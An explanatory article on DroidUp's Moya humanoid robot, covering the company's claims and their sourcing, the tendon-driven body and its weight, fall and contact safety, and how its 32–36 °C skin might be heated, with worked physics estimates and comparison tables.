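# How DroidUp's Moya Humanoid Works: Warm Skin, Camera Eyes, Facial Expressions and Walking

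## What DroidUp showed and what it has disclosed

Moya is a humanoid robot that the Shanghai company DroidUp unveiled in late January 2026. It is shaped like a young woman, stands 1.65 m tall and weighs about 32 kg, according to early coverage. It has a silicone-covered face, soft padding over its frame, and heated skin that stays at 32 to 36 °C, according to DroidUp. It walks on two legs, turns its eyes to a person in front of it, smiles and nods. DroidUp intends it for jobs that mostly involve dealing with people, such as reception, elderly care and teaching.

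DroidUp has published very little about how it solved the extra engineering problems of making a humanoid robot look and feel human. The body has to be light enough to stand safely beside a frail person. The skin has to stay warm without burning anyone or draining the battery, and the face has to move in time with the voice.

### The company behind Moya

DroidUp, called Zhuoyide in Chinese, has as its founder and chief executive Li Qingdu, a professor at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology who has long worked on two-legged walking. Zhang (2025), in *Safety and Scenario Adaptation Are Key to Unlocking Humanoid Robot Mass Production*, dates the company to 2021, when it was called Shenzhen Xingzhe Robotics Technology. An earlier robot in the same line, Xingzhe No. 1, walked more than 134 km in 2015 on 0.8 kWh of electricity and took a Guinness record from Cornell University.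 It used about 6 watt-hours per kilometre, roughly a tenth of a laptop battery's capacity.

The company has continued to focus on low weight and low energy use. In 2024 it raised 100 million yuan (about $14 million) and released Walker II, a humanoid with tendon drive, in which motors pull cables to move joints elsewhere in the body. Walker II came third in the humanoid half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, and Walker III followed that July. "Walker" is a translation of the Chinese *Xingzhe*. UBTECH, a larger Chinese robot maker, sells an unrelated humanoid called Walker S2, so a search for "Walker robot specifications" will mostly return results about UBTECH's robot.

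DroidUp works from Zhangjiang Robot Valley, a Shanghai industrial park with about 100 robotics companies. At a partner conference there in December 2025, Li said that DroidUp would concentrate on business customers until 2027. International Services Shanghai's *Robot valley forges alliances to fuel robotics innovation* (2025) lists Li's intended uses as tourism performances, security patrols, and research and education, with no mention of companionship. DroidUp presented Moya about seven weeks after the conference.

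### The unveiling and the June update

DroidUp showed Moya at the opening of its new headquarters and showroom in the valley, according to eWeek's *China Unveils World’s First ‘Biomimetic AI Robot’ Capable of Human-Like Walking* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *165 cm, 32 kg... "Moya, It's Unsettling Because It Looks Too Human* dates the event to 30 January, which is plausible but rests on one outlet, Interesting Engineering. eWeek and Thu Thao's *China debuts world’s first biomimetic AI robot with humanlike gait* (2026) give only late January.

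Visitors saw several Moyas with slightly different faces, according to BGR's *This New Chinese Robot Brings The Uncanny Valley To Your Home*, which misprints the year as 2025. DroidUp treats Moya as a configurable platform and plans a male version. New Atlas' *She walks, shows emotion, holds eye contact and is warm* quotes a translated statement in which DroidUp promises a "highly customizable bionic head" and attributes the smooth walk to a "cerebellar motor control model". The company also mentioned a lattice material used in place of muscle under the skin.

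DroidUp calls Moya the world's first fully biomimetic embodied intelligent robot. "Biomimetic" means the design copies a living body, and "embodied" means the software senses and acts through a physical machine, but neither term has a testable threshold.

In June 2026 the company showed Moya again, at a supply-chain conference in Zhangjiang, and the description had changed. According to *全球首款完全仿生机器人Moya进化登场*, an 18 June report by the Chinese technology site ITBear, Moya now weighed 30 kg, had more than 100 degrees of freedom and was ready for mass production, but use in private homes was still two to three years away. The article reads like promotional copy. It praises Moya's "relaxed" air, quotes no engineer and includes no test data, so its figures deserve little trust.

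### Actuators, sensors and the loop between them

An actuator is a device that moves part of a robot, usually an electric motor with gears. A small motor spins fast but weakly, so the gears convert its motion into the slow, forceful turning a knee needs. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving. A knee that bends and straightens has one, an eyeball that turns sideways and up and down has two, and a shoulder has three.

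A sensor converts a physical quantity into a signal. Cameras and microphones are sensors, and so are encoders, which measure the angle of a motor shaft or joint. An inertial measurement unit, a kind of chip also found in phones, measures how the trunk tilts and accelerates.

Software connects these parts in a loop. If a visitor steps to the robot's left, a program locates the face in the camera image and computes the angle between it and the robot's current line of sight. A controller converts that angle into commands for the eye and neck motors, and encoders measure how far the motors actually turned. The program then uses the next image to find the remaining error, and the cycle repeats until the error is small.

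A humanoid runs several such loops at different speeds. Balance needs the fastest ones, with software correcting the robot's posture hundreds of times a second, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* Speech can be slower, since an extra second's delay causes only an awkward pause. Designers therefore tend to keep balance separate from the slower software that handles speech and vision. DroidUp's "cerebellar" model is named after the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, and presumably runs the fast loops. DroidSoul, the company's name for the software that combines sight, hearing, touch and posture sensing, would then sit above it. Both roles are guesses from the names, since DroidUp has published no diagram of the system.

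These terms allow a rough check of the figure of "more than 100 degrees of freedom". Humanoids commonly have six in each leg, seven in each arm and three in the waist, for a total of 29. In *Moya Biometric Robot Has 92% Human Walking Accuracy & Body Heat*, da Costa puts the number in the head at 25. To reach 100, each hand would need about 23, roughly as many as a human hand has. That is possible, though it would put Moya's hands among the most articulated on any robot. Alternatively, the total may include joints that cannot move independently, such as a fingertip that curls whenever the rest of the finger does, which a strict count would leave out.

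### What the published figures rest on

Some figures for Moya are company claims, meaning that coverage attributes them to DroidUp and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Other features are visible in footage. Outlets repeat the remaining figures without naming a document or a person as the source. Where there is no evidence of these kinds, it is still possible to infer from physics and comparable robots what a machine like Moya would need, but not what DroidUp built.

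The Asia Business Daily describes smiles, nods, eye contact and a somewhat mechanical walk in the South China Morning Post's video. Stuff's *Meet Moya, the warm-skinned AI robot* adds raised eyebrows and a turn of the head. Footage is the best evidence available, and it confirms that the face moves, but viewers cannot tell whether Moya's software chose a smile in response to a person, played a stored sequence, or followed an operator's command. Werner notes in *DroidUp Shows ‘Biomimetic’ Humanoid Robot* that the demonstrations took place mainly in controlled settings such as exhibitions, where any of the three would be easy to arrange.

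| Feature | Figure or description | Grade | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.65 m | No clear origin | Consistent across coverage, and probably DroidUp's own number |
| Mass | 32 kg in early coverage, 30 kg in June | No clear origin | ITBear gives the lower figure |
| Skin temperature | 32 to 36 °C | Company claim | No published measurement |
| Eye cameras | One or more cameras behind the eyes | Company claim | Stuff places a single camera between the eyes |
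| Facial movement | Smile, raised eyebrows, eye contact | Visible in footage | What triggers the movements is unknown |
| Range of emotion | Joy, anger, sorrow and happiness | Company claim | From the statement that New Atlas quotes |
| Degrees of freedom in the head | 25 | No clear origin | da Costa names no source |
| Degrees of freedom in the whole body | More than 100 | No clear origin | From ITBear, with no breakdown |
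| Walking | Slow steps on indoor floors | Visible in footage | Commentators find the gait stiff |
| Likeness to human walking | 92% | Company claim | No published method |
| Price | 1.2 million yuan (about $173,000) | No clear origin | Coverage leads back to the South China Morning Post's video |
| Market launch | Late 2026 | Company claim | The Asia Business Daily found no official sales schedule |

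The 92% figure for Moya's walking is the most widely repeated and the least supported. TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* points out that nobody has explained how DroidUp measured it. By April the figure had also changed. eWeek's *China’s $170K ‘Social Companion’ Robot Draws Awe, Unease Worldwide* (2026) describes movements "up to 90% similar to human motion", a weaker claim that covers more than walking.

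Psychologists use "microexpression" for an involuntary expression that lasts a fraction of a second, but DroidUp and the press use it for any subtle movement of the face. In August 2026, Li said that most bionic robots were still at the stage of refining gaze and facial microexpressions, according to 新浪网's *李清都称仿生机器人现处微表情阶段，攻克情商难题是进化方向* (2026).

Some published figures belong to a different robot. Moya reportedly walks on a platform called Walker 3, the same name as Walker III, but eWeek traces this to the website RoboHorizon by way of Interesting Engineering, not to a DroidUp document. Stuff quotes a speed of 3 m per second for the Walker 3 skeleton. That is a jogging pace, since people walk at about 1.4 m per second, and the footage of Moya shows nothing like it. The six-hour battery life that Zhang gives for Walker III is not evidence of Moya's battery life, because Moya also has to power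 a heated skin.

### Two conflicts in the numbers

The 32 and 30 kg figures may differ because a second version is lighter, but rounding is at least as likely an explanation. Zhang lists Walker III at 38 kg, yet in the same interview Li describes DroidUp's 1.7 m robot as weighing "only around 30 kilograms", so the company seems to use 30 kg as a round number for a light humanoid. Until DroidUp publishes a weight for a stated configuration, 32 kg is the better figure for calculations because it is less rounded.

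Moya weighs 6 kg less than Walker III, the platform supposedly inside it, even though Moya also carries skin, padding and a motorised face. The difference in height does not explain the gap, because a 38 kg robot scaled down proportionally from 1.7 m to 1.65 m would still weigh about 35 kg. DroidUp may have stripped down the frame for Moya, or the two figures may cover different things, for instance if only one includes the battery.

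Reports also disagree on the price. eWeek, TechRadar and The Asia Business Daily all give about 1.2 million yuan, while da Costa gives about $9,000. The discrepancy probably comes from the ¥ sign, which stands for both the Chinese yuan and the Japanese yen. Stuff printed the price as 1.2 million yen, which is $8,000 at 150 yen to the dollar, close to da Costa's figure.

The lower price, roughly 62,000 yuan, would also make little commercial sense. In 2025 Li told Zhang that about 150,000 yuan was a healthy price for a humanoid and that anything too cheap would put quality and after-sales service at risk. UBTECH's U1, a lifelike companion robot that went on sale in June 2026, costs from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan, according to 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics newspaper. A price of 1.2 million yuan would put Moya above the whole U1 range, but that figure comes from the press. The reseller MVSHOP's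 page, *DroidUp · MOYA*, labels the $173,000 price as reported and refers buyers to DroidUp for a quote.

### Orders, deliveries and the home market

In the months after the unveiling, Werner found no confirmed customers, production volumes or field trials. ITBear's June article, by contrast, claims orders from leading customers in several industries and working deployments in several settings, but it names none of them. MVSHOP takes requests for Moya but will not open a checkout until it has validated stock and a distribution agreement.

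It remains unconfirmed whether any customer had received a Moya by early December 2026. The phrase "ready for mass production" doesn't confirm deliveries, because a company can finish a design and line up suppliers long before it ships anything. In September 2025, DroidUp gave Zhang a forecast of 2,000 to 5,000 robots for 2026, but that was in answer to a question about Walker II and Walker III, before Moya was unveiled. An account from a named buyer of Moya working outside an exhibition hall would be much stronger evidence.

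Private buyers will wait longer, until 2028 or 2029 if the timeline of two to three years that ITBear gave in June 2026 holds. In July, 中国电子报 listed DroidUp among the companies that sell mainly to businesses and are hesitant about selling for home use. Li expressed concern about the ethical risk of emotional companionship for adults. DroidUp's marketing has been less cautious. In April, eWeek described separate DroidUp material that presents a customisable Moya as an AI "robot girlfriend".

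## Building a light body with cables in place of joint motors

Motors are among the heaviest parts of a humanoid, and most designers put one at each joint. Tendon drive, which DroidUp already used in Walker II, lets designers put the motors in the trunk or around the hips and run cables down the limbs. The human hand works similarly, since most of the muscles that curl the fingers are in the forearm. DroidUp says Moya uses tendon drive but has not published a drawing of it.

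### Why the position of a motor matters

UBTECH's Walker Tienkung is a typical robot with motors at the joints. Each joint is a compact unit containing a motor, a reducer (gearbox) and an encoder. The joint follows its motor closely because almost nothing lies between them, but the hip motor has to swing the weight of the knee and ankle motors at every step.

How much effort that takes depends on rotational inertia, which measures how hard it is to start or stop a swing. For a compact object, it equals mr², where m is the mass and r is the distance from the pivot. A 1 kg knee motor 0.4 m below the hip adds 1 × 0.4² = 0.16 kg m², and moving it up to the hip removes nearly all of that. By comparison, a 3 kg leg without the motor, treated as a uniform rod 0.8 m long, has 0.64 kg m². If the leg swings 20° forward and 20° back once a second, moving the motor lowers the peak torque (turning force)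 at the hip by about 2.2 N m.

A motor at the ankle adds more to the leg's moment of inertia than one of equal mass at the knee, because inertia increases with the square of the distance from the hip. Half a kilogram at 0.8 m adds 0.32 kg m², twice as much as 1 kg at the knee. The human foot weighs only about 1 kg but can deliver up to 104 N m, according to *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026). It can be that light because the muscles that produce most of the torque are in the calf.

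Chains and rigid linkages also allow motors to sit higher in the leg. *A Chain-Driven, Sandwich-Legged Quadruped Robot* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with its knee motors beside the hips. The humanoid leg in *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling* (2026) uses rigid linkages. That leg weighs 6 kg, but its foot responds to a push like a free 0.37 kg object. The end of a rigid 6 kg rod hanging from the hip would respond like a 2 kg object.

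Moving a motor does not make it lighter, though. *Design of a Compact Cable-driven 4-DoF Salamander Robotic Limb* (2026) compares a cable-driven limb with one that has motors at the joints. The cable-driven limb was lighter mainly because its gear ratios allowed smaller motors. Putting the heavier motors near the body reduced the limb's inertia. So the position of Moya's motors could explain light arms and legs, but a low total weight also requires lighter motors, a lighter frame or a lighter battery.

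### DroidUp's account of the drive

The fullest description of Moya's drive is in ITBear's promotional article. According to the article, DroidUp groups the motors at the hips and runs high-strength cables across the joints to pull the limbs. This layout reportedly makes the limb ends lighter and movement smoother, allows near-human proportions, and avoids a "rigid impact" in collisions. These are all company claims. Padding and clothes hide the mechanism in footage, and the article doesn't give the number of motors, the cable material or any forces.

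The hips probably hold the leg motors, while the arm motors are probably in the chest or upper arms. The motors for the face are almost certainly in the head. Taken literally, the description has the hip motors moving the arms as well, which would be an odd design because a cable from the hip to the elbow would have to pass the waist and shoulder, and movement at either would tug on it. Huanqiu's *赛博朋克护旗手* (2025), a Chinese news report on Walker II, describes "distributed" motors and a carbon-fibre structure. Either DroidUp regrouped the motors for the newer platform, or the two articles describe their placement loosely.

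Daily Galaxy's *Meet Moya* (2026) is almost certainly wrong to say that Moya uses pneumatic muscles, which are chambers that contract and expand as air enters and leaves. The article names no source for this, while ITBear describes motors and cables, and International Services Shanghai calls DroidUp a specialist in tendon technology. The article also says Moya moves "without a single conventional motor joint in its limbs". There may well be no motor at the knee, but an ordinary electric motor higher up would still move it.

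The confusion may come from the word "muscle", which engineers also use for a motor that pulls a cable. Devanthro's *Roboy 3.0* describes a humanoid with "muscle units", each an electric motor with a spring. The larger type pulls a cable of Dyneema, a strong synthetic fibre, with up to 300 N. Tangermann notes in *This Robot With a Working Human Face Is Incredibly Unsettling* that Moya's actuators click audibly as it walks, but the sound does little to identify them, since gears, cables and air valves can all click.

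### From cable tension to joint movement

A cable turns a joint by pulling at some distance from the joint's axis, usually the radius of a pulley. The torque on the joint is the cable tension times this distance, which is called the moment arm.

Suppose Moya stands on one bent leg, with about 300 N of its weight acting along a line 5 cm behind the knee. Holding the knee at that angle takes a torque of 300 × 0.05 = 15 N m. If the cable runs over a pulley with a 3 cm radius, it has to carry 500 N, about the weight of a 50 kg person. Doubling the radius to 6 cm would halve the tension, but the knee would be bulkier and the motor would have to reel in twice as much cable for the same bend.

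A cable from a motor in the pelvis to the knee must also pass the hip joint. If it runs over a pulley with a 3 cm radius there, swinging the thigh by 20° changes the length of its path by about 1 cm. If the motor holds still, a knee with a pulley of the same size also turns by 20°. This is called joint coupling, because the cable links the two angles and its tension acts on both joints. Software can cancel the unwanted knee movement by having the motor wind or unwind that centimetre as the hip moves. The salamander limb combines a cable path that compensates mechanically with a model that calculates corrections in advance.

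Coupling can also be useful. In the leg with rigid linkages, bending the knee helps lift the front of the foot when it has to clear the floor, and straightening the knee helps the foot push off. The two joints can also share motor capacity. If the knee briefly needs 100 W while the ankle needs 20 W, and the demands then reverse, separate drives would need two 100 W motors. A coupled drive that could split the load evenly would need only two 60 W motors.

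Huanqiu reports that coupling in Walker II lowers the peak power each motor has to supply. If DroidUp kept this coupling for Moya, it would best explain how tendon drive makes the whole robot lighter, not only its limbs.

### Slack, stretch, friction and wear

A cable can pull but not push, so each joint needs either two opposing cables or a spring to return it. The cables also need some tension at rest, or one will go slack when the other pulls. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025) describes a flexible robot arm whose tendons have a resting tension of 208 N for this reason. A joint with a slack cable pauses briefly when it reverses, then jerks or clicks as the cable tightens.

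Cables also stretch. If 500 N lengthens the knee cable by 1 mm, the joint angle is off by 1.9° on a 3 cm pulley, and the ankle, 0.4 m further down, ends up 13 mm from where the motor's encoder would place it. That is enough for a foot to touch the floor early. Huanqiu reports, without test data, that the angle at which Walker II's foot lands is off by at most 0.5°. A cable-driven leg could only achieve that by compensating well for the stretch.

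The usual remedy is to put another encoder on the joint itself. This made the salamander limb more accurate under load, but one joint with a long cable path still followed commands less accurately than its counterpart with a motor at the joint.

Friction takes some of the force wherever a cable slides around a bend. The capstan equation, named after the drum that sailors wind rope around, gives the tension that gets through:

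T_out = T_in × exp(−μθ)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the total bend in radians. With μ = 0.1 and half a turn (θ = π), about 73% of the tension remains after the bend. μ depends on the materials. *Design, Modelling and Experimental Evaluation of a Tendon-driven Wrist Abduction-Adduction Mechanism* (2026) uses 0.04 for a cable in a sheath, while *A Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact between Filaments and Rigid Bodies* (2025) uses 0.2 to simulate a rope around a post.

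| Total bend | μ = 0.04 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a turn | 88% | 73% | 53% |
| One turn | 78% | 53% | 28% |
| Two turns | 60% | 28% | 8% |

Friction from a cable's bends adds up even when the bends go in opposite directions, which is another reason to doubt that cables run from Moya's hips to its hands. Pulleys on bearings lose much less force because they turn with the cable.

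Friction always opposes movement, so it changes direction when the joint does. If 73% of the tension gets through, the motor has to pull with 1.37 times the load to raise a limb, but only 0.73 times the load to lower it. The limb stays still at any tension between these two, so slow gestures stick and then jump.

Cables wear over months, and if a knee cable snaps, the whole robot can fall. *Strong, Accurate, and Low-Cost Robot Manipulator* (2025) warns that friction between neighbouring windings of a cable causes noise, energy loss and early wear. Other warning signs are frayed strands, a growing difference between the motor and joint encoder readings, and a motor that draws more current than before for the same movement.

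Cables are also harder to maintain than a motor at each joint, as the salamander limb's designers found, because their routes and tensioning parts are complicated. DroidUp has not published how often Moya's cables need tightening and replacing, so a buyer would need to ask.

### Elastic tendons without motors

Robotics researchers also use "tendon" for a passive spring that no motor pulls. It stretches as the body moves over the foot and recoils when the foot pushes off, like the human Achilles tendon. DroidUp describes cables that motors pull. Moya could also have passive tendons, but nothing published shows that it does, so research on them is weak evidence of how Moya works.

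In *Gastrocnemius and Power Amplifier Soleus Spring-Tendons Achieve Fast Human-like Walking*, Kiss, Gonen and colleagues (2022) tested such tendons on a two-legged robot 0.49 m tall and weighing about 2.2 kg. It had motors at the hips and knees but only springs at the ankles. One spring crossed only the ankle, like the soleus muscle in the calf, and the other crossed both the ankle and the knee, like the gastrocnemius.

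The robot walked at 0.55 m/s with both springs, 0.57 m/s with only the ankle spring, and 0.35 m/s with only the two-joint spring. Its cost of transport, the energy used per unit of body weight and distance, was about 1.5 in the first two cases and 2.9 in the last. Most of that increase came from the lower speed, since power consumption rose only from 17 or 18 W to 20 W.

The springs may not account for the whole difference, because Kiss and colleagues also adjusted the gait for each set of springs, and the hips swung slightly less in the slow case. A guide kept the trunk upright throughout, so the robot never had to balance.

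In *Sagittal Walking Control of Biped Robot Equipped with Artificial Tendon* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another small biped reached 0.8 m/s, and its trunk tilted no more than 7° forward or back. These results make elastic tendons attractive for a light humanoid, but both robots are much smaller than Moya.

### Can Moya weigh 32 kg?

Moya weighs 32 kg, which is low for a humanoid of its height but not unique. The directory Humanoid Hub lists NEO, a tendon-driven robot from 1X, at 30 kg. Oli, made by LimX Dynamics, is exactly as tall as Moya and weighs up to 55 kg.

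| Robot | Height | Mass | Tendon drive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moya | 1.65 m | 32 kg | Yes, according to DroidUp | Daily Galaxy |
| Walker III | 1.70 m | 38 kg | Yes, according to DroidUp | Zhang |
| NEO | 1.68 m | 30 kg | Yes | Humanoid Hub |
| Oli | 1.65 m | Up to 55 kg | Not stated | LimX Dynamics |
| Walker Tienkung | 1.73 m | 64 to 75 kg | No | UBTECH |

Zhang describes Walker III as more than 20% lighter than its peers. That is true compared with Oli and Walker Tienkung, but Walker III is about 27% heavier than NEO.

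Moya's weight is harder to reconcile with that of Walker III. The link between the two robots is better supported than RoboHorizon's sourcing suggests. Tangermann quotes DroidUp's product director, Tang Jun, who told Shanghai Media Group that Walker III is compact and light enough to fit inside a realistic torso. Tangermann also cites a press release that lists cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, among its sensors. The speed of 3 m/s that Stuff gives for the skeleton is less well sourced. It matches the sprint speed of nearly 3 m/s that Huanqiu had earlier reported for Walker II, so it may belong to the older robot.

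If Moya's skin, padding and motorised face weigh 4 kg, the machine underneath weighs 28 kg, roughly 7 kg less than a Walker III scaled down to Moya's height. The 4 kg figure is a modest assumption, because 2 mm of silicone over the whole body would weigh about 3.5 kg by itself.

The battery could account for the whole difference. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, which is typical for a lithium-ion pack, a 7 kg battery stores 1.4 kWh. That would run a robot drawing an average of about 230 W, a plausible figure for a light humanoid, for the six hours that Zhang gives for Walker III. The 32 kg figure for Moya might therefore exclude the battery, or Moya might carry a much smaller one.

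DroidUp may also have saved weight on joints. UBTECH's 42-joint Walker Tienkung weighs 7 kg more than its 21-joint version, or about a third of a kilogram per extra joint if nothing else differs. At that rate, simpler arms and hands would save several kilograms, but they would be hard to reconcile with the claim of more than 100 degrees of freedom. Moya also doesn't need hard outer covers, and the lattice "muscle" that da Costa mentions would weigh less than solid padding.

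The battery seems the most likely explanation because it is heavy and specifications often leave it out, but this is a guess. Weighing a complete Moya, with its battery, skin and hands, would settle the question.

### Is a light robot a safe robot?

In the interview with Zhang, Li argued that a light robot is safer if it falls, and that a weight of around 30 kg provides "a baseline level of safety even in extreme situations". TechRadar reported one such fall in public, when Xpeng's humanoid Iron toppled while standing at an event in Shenzhen on 31 January 2026.

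Li is right that low weight reduces the harm a fall can do. The energy released in a fall is the body's mass times gravity times the drop in its centre of mass. If Moya's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a complete fall releases at most 32 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 280 J, roughly the energy of a 20 kg suitcase falling from 1.4 m. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at the same height would release about 620 J. A light robot is also easier to lift off someone.

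A lighter robot still falls just as fast. If a rigid 1.65 m figure topples from its feet, its head hits the ground at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) whether it weighs 32 or 70 kg, treating the figure as a uniform rod. A light robot is also easier to knock over. A shove that pushes a 70 kg robot to 0.3 m/s would push a 32 kg one to more than 0.6 m/s.

The robot can also injure someone without falling. A force of 100 N spread over 50 cm² of padded palm produces a mild pressure of 2 N/cm², but the same force through a 1 cm² hard edge produces 50 times the pressure. A hand that pins a person against a wall can keep pressing as hard as its motor allows, however little the robot weighs. Lighter limb ends soften the blow from a moving arm, so ITBear's claim about collisions has some basis. But Moya must have a hard frame under its padding, and its joints and cables could trap a finger.

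Cutting the power, the usual emergency stop, can make a walking robot fall. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for self-balancing machines, ISO 25785-1, but it covers only industrial sites that bar or restrict public access. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots used elsewhere.

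ISO 13482 is therefore the main standard for Moya in a hotel lobby or a school. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, it covers physical contact between robots and people but not medical uses, so a Moya used in treatment would need to meet other rules. In June 2026, a new edition was awaiting approval to replace the 2014 edition. Prather argued in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 presentation for the standards body ASTM, that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and contact with untrained users. The new edition may address some of these concerns.

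Industrial standards also limit the force and pressure of a robot's contact with people. These limits moved from ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2 in 2025, according to the website Humanoid Liability. They do not formally apply to a receptionist robot, but DroidUp could use them as a benchmark. It could press Moya's hands and elbows against force and pressure sensors, then let the robot topple onto a crash-test dummy. DroidUp has published no results from such tests.

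## Keeping soft skin at 32 to 36 °C

According to New Atlas, Moya's silicone skin covers padding that imitates fat and muscle, with a rib cage beneath. DroidUp claims the skin is 32 to 36 °C, about as warm as a person's skin indoors. Li Qingdu told Shanghai Media Group that most robots have hard shells and feel cold. In the same video, which Tangermann quotes, Li said that a robot "that truly serves human life should be warm".

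DroidUp has not disclosed what heats the skin or whether the heat reaches the whole body. It is also unclear what the range means. ITBear describes a constant temperature, but people can easily feel a difference of 4 °C. The two figures could be the temperatures of different body parts (people's hands are usually cooler than their foreheads), the ends of a range the owner can choose from, or the limits within which the skin temperature drifts.

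The padding affects heat as well as touch. Soft foams and gels conduct heat poorly, so padding slows the flow of heat from the skin into the frame. It also slows the escape of heat from the motors.

### How much heat the skin loses

A warm surface in a cooler room loses heat at a rate of

Q = hAΔT

Here Q is the power in watts, A is the surface area, and ΔT is the temperature difference between the surface and the room. The heat transfer coefficient h is the watts lost per square metre for each degree of difference. For skin in still indoor air, h is about 9 W/m²K. Roughly a third of that comes from air movement and the rest from infrared radiation.

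If Moya has 1.6 m² of skin, like a slim adult of the same height, and all of it is bare and heated to 34 °C, it loses about 173 W in a 22 °C room (9 W/m² per °C × 1.6 m² × 12 °C). Heating the skin for six hours would take about 1 kWh, or 5.2 kg of battery at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. That is about a sixth of the weight of a 32 kg robot.

Heating only the face and hands takes much less power. Their area is about 0.15 m², so they lose 16 W, which half a kilogram of battery can supply for six hours.

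Light indoor clothes also reduce heat loss, lowering the effective h under them from 9 to about 5 W/m²K. If they cover everything except the face and hands, the whole body loses about 103 W. *Tactile Genesis* (2026), a study of touch sensors for robot hands, gives the heat loss of human skin at rest as about 60 W/m². Over 1.6 m² that is 96 W, close to the estimate for a dressed Moya.

| Heated area | Power | Energy over six hours | Battery mass |
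|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, bare, in a draught (h = 15) | 288 W | 1.73 kWh | 8.6 kg |
| Whole body, bare, in still air | 173 W | 1.04 kWh | 5.2 kg |
| Whole body, in light clothes | 103 W | 0.62 kWh | 3.1 kg |
| Face and hands only | 16 W | 0.10 kWh | 0.5 kg |

A 1.4 kWh battery would run a light humanoid for six hours at 230 W. Heating the whole skin would cut that to about 3.5 hours without clothes, or about 4.2 hours with them. Heating only the face and hands would cut it to about 5.7 hours.

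DroidUp therefore had a strong reason to heat only the parts that people see and touch, and it probably did. Someone who pats Moya's clothed shoulder feels fabric, so heating under clothes helps only during long contact such as a hug. The company could save more energy by leaving the skin unheated until a visitor approaches. If the silicone on the face and hands is 2 mm thick, a 50 W heater could warm it from room temperature in about two minutes.

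### Wires, water or waste heat

The lightest way to heat skin is to run a current through a thin wire or a printed film. *Bio-Skin* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a silicone pad for robot fingertips. The pad is 20 mm square, and a heating wire inside it uses 2 W to keep it at 32 to 36 °C.

That figure is a poor basis for estimating the power a larger skin would need. Two watts over 4 cm² is 5,000 W/m², about 46 times the 108 W/m² that bare skin at 34 °C loses to a 22 °C room. Much of the heat presumably escapes into the pad's frame and circuit board, and the heater may need its full 2 W only while warming up. A larger skin would need good insulation behind the heater to come close to the estimates above.

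Wires also heat the silicone unevenly, leaving it warmer directly above each wire than between wires. They tolerate bending better than stretching, which is a drawback in a face because smiling stretches the skin. Osawa, Kinbara and colleagues (2021) note in *Soft robotic shell with active thermal display* that newer printed heaters tend to make the surface stiffer and that their wiring could be a problem over large areas.

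Osawa and colleagues used water instead. Their cover for the upper arm of HRP-4, a Japanese humanoid, has 6 mm of foam under 1 mm of gel. Water flows through channels moulded into the foam, 3 mm wide and 10 mm apart. The channels branch so that gripping the arm does not block the flow. Boron nitride powder in the gel raises its thermal conductivity from 0.2 to 0.37 W/mK, compared with 0.16 for ordinary silicone rubber.

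A tank on the robot's back heats or cools the water with Peltier devices, which use electric current to move heat from one face to the other. Their faces are hard ceramic, so placing them directly under the skin would make it feel less soft. The cover's surface could reach any temperature from 15.8 to 66.6 °C. It adjusted to small temperature changes within 10 seconds once the water was ready, but switching from cold to warm took more than a minute. The cover ran for seven hours at 32 °C without leaking, although connections elsewhere in the circuit needed improvement.

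Water spreads heat well but adds weight. Based on the densities Osawa and colleagues give, a 1.6 m² cover would weigh about 3.4 kg with water in its channels, not counting the coatings, pump and tank. Some of that weight would replace padding Moya needs anyway. Their pump moves at most 80 ml per minute. At that rate, water supplying 16 W to a face and hands cools by about 3 °C as it circulates, which is acceptable. A whole bare body would need roughly eight times that flow to keep the drop within 4 °C.

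The third option is to use the robot's own waste heat. A light humanoid draws 230 W, and almost all of it ends up as heat inside the robot. That is more than twice what the skin loses when the robot is fully dressed. But much of this heat is in the wrong place, because tendon drive moves motors away from the hands, where visitors are most likely to touch the robot. Moya also produces less heat standing still than walking.

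A motor directly under the skin would overheat it, which is worse than having no heater. *Tactile Genesis* puts the heat from small, heavily loaded actuators at 1,000 to 5,000 W/m², about 10 to 50 times what bare skin at 34 °C can lose. Fluid could carry this heat to cooler areas, and Osawa and colleagues suggest using their water circuit to cool a robot's joints. But clothed skin at 36 °C loses only about 120 W, so Moya would still need fans or vents to remove the rest.

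| Method | Evenness | Flexibility | Weight | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires or films | Warmer over the wires | Bends well, stretches poorly | Very low | A break leaves an area cold, or a fault overheats it |
| Circulated water | Good while every channel flows | Good in foam and gel | Several kilograms for a whole body | Leaks, blocked channels, a stopped pump |
| Waste heat | Poor unless a fluid spreads it | Depends on how the heat travels | Low, apart from any fluid | Too hot under load, too cold at rest |

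In a robot as light as Moya, heating wires or films most likely warm the face and hands. This is an inference from weight and power, and a photograph of the inside of the skin could easily disprove it.

### Holding the temperature steady

A heater needs a thermostat because skin loses heat at a rate that depends on the room, the clothes and whatever the robot touches. The Bio-Skin pad uses a thermistor, a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature. Below a lower threshold the heating wire runs continuously, and above an upper threshold it is off. In between, the controller switches it on and off rapidly, keeping it on for less of the time as the pad gets warmer. With thresholds of 33 and 35 °C, for instance, a reading of 34.5 °C would give a quarter of full power.

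With this kind of control, the temperature at which the skin settles depends on the room. A colder room draws more heat from the skin, and the controller supplies more heat only when the reading is lower, so the skin settles closer to the lower threshold. Thresholds of 32 and 36 °C would produce the range that DroidUp quotes, though there is no evidence that Moya works this way.

Guo and colleagues put their temperature sensor near the surface, with the heating wire beneath it. A heat flow of 108 W/m² through 2 mm of silicone causes a temperature difference of about 1.4 °C, so a sensor beside the heater would read too high. A sensor at the surface gives an accurate but delayed reading, since heat takes around half a minute to cross the layer. If the heater is powerful, the skin will overshoot its target temperature before the sensor detects it.

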